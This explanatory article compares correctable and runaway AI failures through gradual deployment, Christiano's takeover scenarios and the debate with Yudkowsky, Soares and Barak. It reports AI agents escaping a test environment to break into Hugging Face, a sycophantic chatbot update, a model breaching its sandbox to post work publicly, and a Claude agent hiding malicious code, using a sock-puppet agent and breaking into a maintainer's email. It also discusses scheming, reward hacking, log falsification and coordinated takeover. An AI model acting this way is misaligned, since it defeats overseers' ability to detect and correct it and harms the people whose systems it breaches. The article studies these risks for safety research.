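# Correctable and runaway AI failures: whether early harms allow a change of course

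## What separates a correctable AI failure from a runaway one

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes behave in ways that neither their developers nor their users intended. A *correctable failure* is one that people notice, stop and repair while they still can. A *runaway failure* grows faster than people correct it, or weakens their ability to correct it. Companies deploy AI gradually, and many people expect small failures to show developers what needs fixing. Others expect developers to fix the failures they can see until one occurs that they cannot contain. Nobody has yet observed an irreversible AI failure, so the two groups disagree about what people can predict from the failures so far.

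Two episodes at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, illustrate the difference. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how, in April 2025, the company released an update that made the chatbot flatter its users and encourage rash decisions, and began withdrawing it four days after the release started. The second episode took much longer to understand. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI systems that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. One OpenAI team had seen odd activity in late May. The people who dealt with an outage on 4 July treated it as a security fault and did not realise what the systems had been doing, and testing resumed. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the full incident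 came on 19 July, after the break-in. People then stopped it, so it was not a runaway failure, but it had grown for two weeks while those responsible misunderstood it.

### How developers build, test and release a model

A modern AI system is built around a model, a network of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's *weights*. The model's behaviour is learned rather than written by hand. Developers give it enormous numbers of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes.

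The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives it broad knowledge. In post-training, they shape how it responds by having it imitate good answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises others. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window and filters for harmful content, release it, and continue to monitor and update it.

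Some failures begin in reinforcement learning. Developers have to turn "a good answer" into a score, and a model can get a high score in ways they never intended, which is called *reward hacking*. A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. The term covers both the flattering chatbot and the systems that broke into Hugging Face.

Developers cannot fully predict what training will produce, so they test the result. Before a release, OpenAI gives the model standard sets of questions, has experienced staff talk with it, checks it for dangerous abilities and offers it to a small share of users. Such tests mostly catch problems that someone thought to measure, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for flattery.

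What developers can do after a release depends on who holds the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can change the standing instructions in every conversation or restore the previous version, which took OpenAI about 24 hours in 2025. Other developers let anyone download their weights. This greatly benefits research and people with few resources, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

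An *AI agent* is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to run code, plus software that lets it work towards a goal over many steps. It makes a plan, acts, looks at the result and acts again. Many agents also write out their reasoning before an action or answer, and developers can search this *chain of thought* for signs of trouble. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the use of agents rose sharply during 2025 and that their autonomy rose too. Agents leave people less time to step in than chatbots do, because an agent can delete a file or send a payment itself, without waiting for a person to follow its advice.

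### Releasing AI in steps

*Gradual deployment* means putting AI systems into use in steps of rising capability, scale or autonomy, with a chance to learn between steps. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it takes small steps and keeps measuring because it does not assume that theory alone can predict every problem. OpenAI was once more cautious, and held back an early model, GPT-2, for fear of misuse. It expected powerful AI to arrive in one sudden jump at the time, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. If progress is continuous instead, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

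Gradual deployment can work with agents too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company first gave to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways that no existing test had picked up. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and restored limited access. The company published this account on 20 July 2026, one day after the alert about the agents that had been loose in its research systems. Gradual deployment caught the long-task model's failures early, but OpenAI missed the problem in its research systems for weeks that summer.

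### What correction requires

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) borrows an approach from the engineering of aircraft and other dangerous machinery. A controller (here, the people running an AI system) sends commands to a process, receives reports back, and relies on a mental picture of how the process works. Accidents happen when this loop breaks down, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Applying this idea to the whole life of an AI failure yields six conditions.

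1. **The failure occurs while it is still small.** A flaw may stay hidden until a system has wide access. Many systems may also fail at the same time from a shared cause, which is a *correlated failure*. Developers stack safeguards so that one catches what another lets through, but as Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue, this helps only to the extent that the safeguards do not fail together.
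2. **Someone able to act notices it.** Reports can be missing, late or false, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so that a dangerous tendency may not show up before release. The time from the start of a failure to its recognition by someone able to act is the *detection lag*. From the agents' first improvised message to the July 2026 alert it was 68 days.
3. **They trace it to its root cause**, meaning what produces the failure, as opposed to the form in which they noticed it. Investigators often deal with the event that set off an accident and leave alone the weaknesses in the organisation that allowed it, a mistake that Barrett and colleagues take from the accident researcher Nancy Leveson.
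4. **They can stop it, and will.** An agent may act faster than its controllers can respond, or copies may be out of reach. People may also know that they should switch a system off and refuse, because their revenue or a public service depends on it.
5. **The repair holds.** Penalising a behaviour can teach a model to hide it from monitors, and a shutdown buys little if the same system starts up again unchanged.
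6. **It changes what developers build next.** After a quiet spell, companies and governments may take the absence of accidents as proof that the precautions were unnecessary, and drop them.

A failure can still be correctable when one of these conditions isn't met. If developers miss a failure or repair it badly, it will probably come back, and they can try again as long as it is still small and they can still stop it. OpenAI had more than one chance in 2026. The conditions also affect one another. A failure that takes longer to detect has more time to grow, and a system that has been in use longer has more people who depend on it and will resist a shutdown.

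Hopes for gradual deployment often rest on *warning shots*, which are early, limited and recognisable failures that are evidence of a larger danger. Usage of the term varies. EA Forum's *Warning shot* uses it only for a global catastrophe that lowers later risk by alarming people. It calls anything that raises concern a "warning sign", and a sign that makes the danger common knowledge a "fire alarm". OpenAI applied "warning shot" to its own 2026 incident, which was not a global catastrophe. In any of these senses, the event helps only if people draw the right lesson from it in time.

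### Speed, visibility and reversibility

The harm from a dangerous AI failure can vary independently in how fast it arrives, how visible it is, and whether anyone can undo it. Discussions of these failures often conflate the three.

The 2025 chatbot update was fast. It went out over two days to a service that, by the figure in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week. It was also easy to see, and OpenAI could put the old version back. (That restored the chatbot. It did nothing for anyone who had already acted on bad advice.)

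Dependence on AI could become a slow failure that nobody can reverse. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes people relying on AI systems for so long that they lose essential skills or control over infrastructure, or can no longer agree to shut the systems off. Nothing on any particular day would raise an alarm, and each step may look like an improvement. The case is hypothetical, and nobody knows when the dependence would become permanent, but it doesn't require any system to be fast or hostile.

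Researchers do not agree on whether "loss of control" should cover only cases beyond recovery. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" as well as cases where it is impossible. Gruetzemacher builds on that distinction because recoverable cases call for an emergency plan, while irrecoverable ones can only be addressed beforehand.

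*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures on two scales: severity, or how many people a failure affects and how badly, and persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It calls minor, easily contained failures "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps by giving up a great deal. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. Neither scale measures speed, which seems right because speed matters mainly when it leaves people too little time to interrupt the harm.

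The *point of no return* is the moment after which people can no longer regain control, whether or not anyone notices it. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that it could come years before any visible takeover. In one of his examples, a developer still has a superhuman system safely locked up and no harm has occurred, but it is already too late because nobody knows how to make such a system safe, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them. He allows that people might also lose control gradually over several years, without a single point of no return. Either way, the absence of visible harm is weak evidence that people still have time.

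### What the evidence can establish

An argument can show how correction could fail, and a mathematical model can show which quantities would determine whether it does, such as how fast a failure spreads compared with how fast people find it. But neither can give the actual values of those quantities.

Experiments provide more direct evidence about loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight traits that could contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. The review assesses whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole trait, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. No study scored high on the last criterion. The review grades the evidence overall as "weakly plausible",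 which is not an estimate of probability, and it concerns models from before mid-2025. Better experiments may not close the gap between tests and real use, because researchers would have to give a system a real opportunity to escape to find out whether it would do so and survive, and responsible researchers will not do that.

The record of deployed systems is more realistic than laboratory tests, but it is biased because it includes only failures that somebody noticed, and people mostly notice failures while they can still do something about them. Uuk and colleagues warn that the worst incidents might be impossible to detect, attribute or recover from. Both camps would therefore predict a long list of repaired failures. The list would favour the optimists more if it showed that repairs fixed root causes and that people detected failures sooner as systems grew more capable.

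The 2026 incident is a single case from tests with reduced safeguards, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents happen, but it is evidence about what is possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By August 2026, OpenAI had written that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

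Other technologies are the best source on how institutions behave under pressure, because they have longer histories and some have done irreversible damage. They are a poorer guide to how a failing AI system would behave. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt a falling stock market, for accidental losses of control, because such failures stop once someone breaks the connections that drive them. But a misaligned AI system, unlike a reactor, might work against the people trying to shut it down.

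## Christiano's argument that small failures are fixed until a large one cannot be

In 2019 Paul Christiano described how a society could repair one AI failure after another and still lose control. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He once led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. He joined the board of the company's non-profit foundation in September 2026.

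His post, *What failure looks like* (2019), rejects the popular picture of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly takes over. In the first half of his story, people slowly lose the ability to steer society because they optimise what they can measure. In the second half, power-seeking AI systems behave well as long as people can stop them. Christiano was describing what would happen if alignment research failed, though he wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would do well enough to avoid catastrophe.

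### Getting what people can measure

Trial and error works well when people can measure the result soon afterwards. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help was any good. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expected it to favour measurable goals even more than existing institutions do.

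In Christiano's scenario, companies, police forces and legislatures would use AI to improve measurable stand-ins for what people care about, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. After a while, improving the stand-ins would no longer improve what people care about. For example, the easiest way to lower reported crime might be to suppress complaints. At first people would notice this, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. Christiano thought such repairs would work until the world became too complicated for people to diagnose. They would then need AI systems to make the repairs, and those systems would also have learned to score well on something measurable. Meanwhile people really would be getting richer, and sensible observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

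Tobias Baumann objected in the comments that organisations have always pursued what is easy to measure and have usually contained the harm. Christiano replied that machine learning at the time largely amounted to trying many things and doing more of what worked, though he agreed that AI in general need not be like this. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, expected people to use the same systems to improve their own reasoning. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI improves faster at hitting targets than at helping people see when a target no longer reflects what they care about. Christiano gave a reason to fear that it will, but he offered no measurements.

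Reversing course would also get harder over time. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared future AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated the world's work. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to take it back.

Jan Kulveit, who had offered some reasons for "careful optimism" in a comment on Christiano's post, later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes a permanent loss of control with no abrupt event. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, people lose that leverage, and their votes and purchases also count for less. Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely, because economic power shapes politics and culture. Christiano's account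 leans more on hostile systems. The commenter Mau quotes a later clarification in which Christiano calls misaligned power-seeking the main way that the measurement problem gets locked in. The difference matters for gradual deployment because developers have nothing to repair or learn from if no single step looks like a failure.

### Small failures and their repair

The second half of Christiano's story concerns systems that tend to expand their own influence. He meant power in a broad sense, with control of the military as a central example. Companies obsessed with growth already behave somewhat like such systems.

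Training could produce such a system without anyone intending it. The algorithm tries a huge number of variations on a model and keeps those that score well. A model that pursued influence and understood its situation would also score well, because a good score gets a model into use. When a reader complained that this sounded circular, Christiano gave the example of a model whose only aim is to have many paperclips in the distant future. It could work out that doing well in training would help it get them, and training would then keep it. Its score would not distinguish it from a model that simply did what its developers wanted.

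Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often this would happen. One reason to expect it often is that influence is useful for a wide range of aims, while the aim the developers intended is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes a model gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it could pretend convincingly. Kulveit suggested that pretending takes extra computation, in which case developers could partly suppress it by rewarding models for using less. Christiano still found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. The rest of his argument depends on this claim, which in 2019 he could support only with considerations like these.

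Some of these systems would fail visibly. An automated company might take the money and run, or an automated police system might seize resources to prevent its own shutdown. People would understand roughly what was happening but struggle to estimate the overall danger, and serious precautions might be expensive. They might therefore do little until there was a clear warning shot. Christiano worried that if people were good at stopping small failures early, a medium-sized warning shot might never come.

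Christiano described a mechanism for this in a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. Suppose a model cares only about the score it finally receives. It could flatter its evaluators, write code that fools their tests, falsify the logs or compromise a server so that nobody can investigate. Each of these backfires if people eventually find out and mark the model down. Only a takeover that leaves nobody able to correct the score avoids that risk. Penalising the smaller attempts might teach a model never to cheat, or it might teach it to cheat only when people cannot catch it. Christiano said he did not know which of the two training would produce. He called the danger "overfitting to the problems you're able to correct", meaning that the model learns which acts people punish but misses the general rule.

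Holden Karnofsky tells a longer story about the same mechanism in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on Cold Takes. Customer-service chatbots first give false or offensive answers, companies train them to stop, and the problem mostly goes away. More capable systems later fake research results and steal money from bank accounts, and companies train them to stop too. An executive points to a chart showing that incidents have become rarer as models have become more powerful, and extends the line towards zero. A colleague replies that the models may simply have got better at avoiding detection. Both explanations predict the same chart, so more data of this kind cannot settle the dispute. Researchers try to settle it by examining the models' internal workings, but people disagree about how to interpret the findings.

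The society in Karnofsky's story does get larger warnings. AI systems inside a bank switch off its security so that others can rob it, and many people demand a halt to development. But others insist that their country must stay ahead, and by the time anyone has diagnosed an incident, developers have greatly improved the system responsible. Karnofsky assumes that people prepare badly, and he says his case for worrying is nowhere near watertight. Still, the story shows that Christiano's conclusion doesn't depend on a lack of warnings, because people could see them and fail to agree on what to do.

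Donald Hobson argued for optimism in a comment on Christiano's post. He imagined a system that controls a city's traffic lights and learns only by trial and error. It might send drivers round in circles, since a moving car doesn't count as stuck in a jam. If nobody had told it that crashes were bad, it would have to cause several obvious ones before it learned to cause only those it could blame on someone else. By then the city would probably have modified it or switched it off. If many such systems were in use, people would learn their common faults.

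This argument is a good one for systems that can learn how people will react only by provoking them. It is weaker for a system that can predict which misbehaviour people will detect, because such a system can avoid the early mistakes that would reveal the problem. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano as saying that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

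### When recovery is no longer possible

As people hand over more work, society eventually reaches a stage where it could not recover from a correlated failure of its automated systems. There may be no visible sign that this has happened. Before this stage, a system that openly disobeys loses its influence, because people shut it down and keep using the others. Afterwards, a system that seeks influence may have more to gain from the aftermath of a general breakdown than from continuing to be useful. Its behaviour can therefore reverse without any change in its aims, and a good record from the earlier period would not have predicted this.

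Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Society is less able to recover at such times, so a degree of dependence that it could survive in an ordinary year becomes unsurvivable in a crisis first. The crisis also provides the initial shock. A few systems fail because their surroundings no longer resemble anything in their training. Their failures make the surroundings stranger for the other systems, which begin to fail as well, and frightened people add errors of their own. (It could also happen quietly. Military leaders might give an order, find that nothing obeys it, and then discover that their means of restoring control have the same problem.)

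Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, reread the post about a year after it appeared and found this part too vague, because Christiano had not explained what makes a shock too large for society to recover from. Ngo asked whether AI systems would need control of the military or only of basic infrastructure, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. He became less confident in the scenario as a result. His criticism is fair, because a threshold that nobody can locate gives little guidance on when to stop. Christiano did guess in the 2023 talk that if every system trained with deep learning had turned against people at that moment, people would probably have been fine.

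### Would the systems police one another?

Ngo had made a different objection when the post first appeared. He argued that the most influential AI systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and strengthen society's safeguards. He compared them to the world's leaders. Humanity might not recover if every head of government launched a coup on the same day, but that is unlikely because they have no way to coordinate and bind one another afterwards.

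The computer scientist Wei Dai answered him. Dai suggested that a catastrophe might be a faster or surer way for the systems to gain influence than working within the rules, especially if they expected people to unite later and take that influence back. People might even voluntarily hand over more power to get help with the disaster. He also didn't think the systems would need much coordination, since many military commanders in China's warlord era seized power for themselves without any strong agreement among them. Ngo replied that a coordinated takeover seems difficult if each system is about as powerful as a company is now, but fairly easy if each is about as powerful as a country.

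In 2023, Christiano accepted much of Ngo's point. He said one misbehaving system would not usually matter, because other AI systems would oppose it or alert people. But whether a takeover attempt is worthwhile depends on what the other systems do, so there are two stable situations: every system cooperates with people because it expects the rest to crush a rebel, or every system joins a takeover because it expects the rest to join. Ngo's argument accounts for how the first situation sustains itself, but not for what might tip the world into the second.

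A war could trigger a failure too large to correct, because it would make strange behaviour harder to notice and stop. A cascade could also trigger one, if some AI systems act as though a takeover will succeed and the resulting chaos makes success look more likely to other systems, so that more of them join. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems it takes to start the cascade. The argument requires many systems to share the same defect. This is plausible if developers build them in similar ways, but whether the systems do share a defect would have to be measured.

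The commenter niplav noticed a tension here that favours the optimists. Each system has a reason to move before its rivals do, and an early attempt would alert people. Christiano agreed in his talk that small local failures could be "a great source of evidence", but he was afraid that developers would waste that evidence by simply training the models not to repeat that particular failure.

### Can people stay half in control?

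The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the world could stay for long in Christiano's in-between condition. If people have fairly well aligned AI, Shulman argued, they will immediately use it to make better aligned AI and to undo earlier damage, such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks. If they can no longer undo such damage, he argued, they will lose nearly all control of the future. He could imagine one exception, in which AI systems take over some countries while others stay under human control.

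If Shulman is right, there would be little time for the first half of Christiano's story, and a fairly small difference in how well aligned the systems were at the critical time could decide the outcome. A commenter called SoerenMind questioned Shulman's good outcome, arguing that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. Even if the systems were helpful most of the time, the method would therefore work only if people could check their answers, and in that case supervising the systems would have been relatively easy anyway.

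He also complained that readers had come away thinking that nobody takes over by force in Christiano's scenarios. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the second half, and that an armed takeover would follow soon after things had gone wrong. "Perhaps you have O(year)", he wrote, meaning something on the order of a year. He made this remark in passing, with no calculation behind it, and said the interval would depend mostly on how early alignment failed. People might have less time than that to act, since part of the interval could fall after the point of no return. For scale, the 68-day detection lag in OpenAI's 2026 incident is almost a fifth of a year.

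### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

Christiano returned to the subject in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. As Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026), he opened with what he called his most important sentence, which warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

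Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, records an interview a few days later in which he said the risk of takeover over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. He gave about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI would be much better than people at almost everything within a year. These figures are one expert's judgement, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. They are far gloomier than his 2019 comments, though those had no deadline and did not assume a race. He said the last three to six months had changed the picture. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports his view that recent events in the field were about what one would expect just before "something really bad would happen".

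One of his examples came from a test of Anthropic's model Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that an agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub while attempting a task. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to argue its case. It also broke into a maintainer's email. People found out, so by the logic of the 2023 talk this was a failed half-measure. Its value as a warning depends on whether developers look for the cause or only train away the behaviour.

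Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds Christiano's picture, apart from the timing, very close to what he might have outlined in 2016. The setting, however, differs from that of Christiano's 2019 post, where AI systems had already spread through the economy before control failed. In the newer scenario, as Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a group of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company, copies itself out, and spreads through the internet's infrastructure in billions of copies before overthrowing the government. Christiano had allowed for this in 2019, writing that with fast enough progress the same problems would occur inside a laboratory and broad deployment beforehand would become less likely. The public would then have fewer small failures to learn from, which is a problem for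 anyone relying on gradual deployment.

He also doubted that people could respond in time. In the interview he said that risk assessment and governance were probably too immature for people to notice when things began to go wrong. According to Gibbs, he said in the lectures that an AI system could recruit human allies and spread confusion while a government was trying to shut it down, leaving ordinary people unable to tell whether the trouble came from the AI or from officials abusing their power.

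He told the audience, "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough". He wanted companies to stop training bigger and smarter models now, until they and governments had built the means to slow down later. Part of his reason was that if a company makes a very powerful model and then holds it back as unsafe, someone may steal it. He thought one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad outcome was that the United States would conclude that further development was unsafe only after an adversary had obtained the important technology. Policymakers would then have to choose between continuing development they believed to be dangerous and stopping while the other country went ahead.

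## Whether early failures teach what later systems require

A developer who deploys AI in small steps expects the lessons of one system to hold for the next. Christiano feared that developers would waste those lessons, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt the lessons would be enough even if developers used them well. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue against building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

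### OpenAI's case for learning from use

Iterative deployment, which OpenAI set out as a doctrine in March 2025, depends on gradual progress. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, its surprises should be only a little worse than those people have already dealt with, and developers can test the next system for them. On this view, the company wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI also wanted to give society time to adapt.

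In 2026, for example, OpenAI tried out a model for long tasks on its own staff. OpenAI had the model attempt a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same point.

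The harm was trivial, but OpenAI couldn't undo it, because other contestants saw the method before the company closed the post, and they used it. When OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved, they caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the rest minor. This is how gradual deployment is supposed to work. But the replay covered only failures people had already noticed. Further study of the earlier models probably wouldn't have revealed the new model's persistence either, because the earlier models gave up.

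OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and expected that it might have to keep some future models in secure settings or offer them only to trusted users. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at the company, still complained that the document subtly favoured releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence would be hard to produce for a danger that nobody has seen yet.

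*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), by a MIRI author, criticizes OpenAI for treating continuous progress as safer than sudden progress. In forecasting, "continuous" only means that progress follows the earlier trend, and a trend can be both predictable and very steep. OpenAI itself expected AI to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s. (The MIRI author took this to mean centuries of change in a few years, but OpenAI had written only that the change would start within a few years.) The criticism is sound, because small steps help people learn only if there is enough time between them to find out what went wrong.

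The same author objected to OpenAI's hope that more capable AI would help align superintelligence, which the company admitted was "not yet proven". Nobody knows whether AI will be able to solve alignment before it can cause a catastrophe. The author thought a company taking this risk should have to show that it is safe.

OpenAI's doctrine was mainly about releasing models, but the company was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had described three stages: containment during research, monitored use by staff, and release to outsiders. OpenAI also said it would push for international agreement on when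 development should "slow or stop". The company still believes in proceeding by steps, but it now treats training as a step that can itself do harm. It also conceded, and Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

### A first try that has to work

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone and cannot resist people who want to change its goals, and an "after", when a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Developers can observe failures and repair them only in the first period. Their methods then have to work in the second period without having been tested there, because nobody would survive a failed test to learn from it. This is the *first critical try*, the first attempt in which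 failure is irreversible, though developers may have made thousands of attempts before it.

The comments under Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) quote the book's online supplement, which explains why an AI that behaves well before it can take over might not do so afterward. In its example, you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. He behaves well. But the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, and he has no army to send against parliament, so the trial doesn't show what he would do if he had one. An AI may likewise behave well because it has no realistic chance of taking over.

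Researchers could try to trick an AI into thinking it had such a chance, or study its internal workings to predict what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of how the AI thinks, and that its thinking is likely to change a great deal as it becomes more capable. If it designs its own successors, their internal workings may differ even more from anything researchers have studied. The argument doesn't require capability to increase suddenly, since developers eventually have to cross from one period to the other even if progress is gradual.

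Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers learn much from the failures they do see. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), another supplement to their book, they compare AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. Engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. Pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. AI developers, by contrast, retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares liken the developers to alchemists who saw their colleagues go mad but did not know that mercury was the poison.

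If developers learned to trace failures to their root causes, as NASA could during Apollo, early failures would teach them a good deal. The Bob problem would remain, because it concerns motives that appear only when there is an opportunity to act on them. But the difference between the two periods doesn't prove that a method will fail in the second. A commenter under Barak's review pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A method will carry over if the two situations are alike in the respects that make it work.

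### Christiano's reply

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that alignment has to succeed on the first "critical" try with the claim that "you can't learn anything about alignment" from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second. He wrote that researchers can build small models of alignment failures and try to meet standards for understanding AI systems' internal workings that they cannot meet yet. They can find out that a method is bad without causing an irreversible failure.

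Yudkowsky had also argued that people would fail to see many problems in advance, because an AI might learn to look aligned and deceive its developers. Christiano replied that researchers can study this kind of deception early. If they never solve it, they will fail to align AI regardless of what other problems it hides, but solving it would let them see those problems. He therefore considered deception an extremely important problem that doesn't add much to the overall difficulty.

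He gave another reason to expect evidence. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive work, so an AI that concealed its abilities would score badly and training would change it. Before any system can design a devastating new technology, people should therefore see systems that can design slightly less impressive ones. This argument is good for capabilities but weaker for aims, which a system can hide even while showing everything it can do.

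Christiano worried mainly about institutions. In most fields, people argue about methods until a visible failure settles the argument. But companies can probably build profitable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it in time. He thought this made the institutional problem "vastly harder" and the scientific problem only somewhat harder. He also did not expect an agreed "fire alarm". On his view, early failures would give developers useful information, but developers could still ignore it.

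Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim in their book that early work teaches nothing. A commenter on Barak's review calls that reading a straw man and cites their comparison with a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can hardly adjust after launch. The remaining disagreement is about how much of what people learn from early systems will still be true of later ones.

### Whether the change is sharp

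Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues that there will be many Bobs rather than a single crossing. The first do short coding tasks. Later ones do an intern's work, then manage teams of other Bobs, and eventually one might run a real town and then a province. For the test to mislead people, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak considers this possible but highly unlikely. If AI development ends in disaster, he expects that people will have "had many shots and missed them all".

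Barak also thinks takeover is too coarse a category. Skill at hacking and at designing weapons will arrive at different times, and so will any tendency to act covertly or to resist changes to a system's goals. He argues that a model would show no sign of these tendencies only if it cared about nothing except taking over the world and was content to wait for a later generation of models to do it. He accepts that current alignment methods may not improve fast enough, in which case he expects a series of growing disasters that people fail to address.

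Someone asked what would happen if all the scheming models were allied, each willing to let a later one take over. Researchers could then study only the models too weak to hide their scheming, and those might differ from the stronger ones in the ways that matter. A method that seemed to remove the scheming might only have made it slightly harder to detect. Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest things to study but still expected useful results, even if they showed that the problem was getting worse.

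Another commenter showed how gradual progress could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chances of taking over rises from zero by one percentage point a day, and it will act when the estimate reaches 23%. Everything looks fine for 22 days. A cautious company might trick one copy into believing its chances were five points higher than they were, so that it acted on day 18. The company would then have an 82% chance of catching it and learning something, and an 18% chance of losing. Nobody knows whether an AI would decide this way or where its threshold would be, but the example shows why provoking a warning shot shortly before the real attempt would come may be dangerous.

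Even if progress is continuous, developers may face more than one test. A different commenter described a repeated game in which a single loss is final. Every year brings a more capable system, and success with the last one doesn't protect people if the same methods fail on the next. If ten generations each carried a 5% chance of irreversible failure, people would get through all ten about 60% of the time. Barak hopes that practice would lower the chance with each generation, while MIRI's position is that it could rise because the systems get harder to control.

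Other reviewers thought the argument left too much open. The reviewer in Lawfare, an online magazine about law and security, considered the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman AI arrives. A commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* estimated that if researchers had three years to work on nearly human-level AI, a takeover would look three times less likely. That number is a guess, but it suggests that even people who accept a "before" and an "after" should care a great deal about how long the "before" lasts.

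### Whether to expect warning shots

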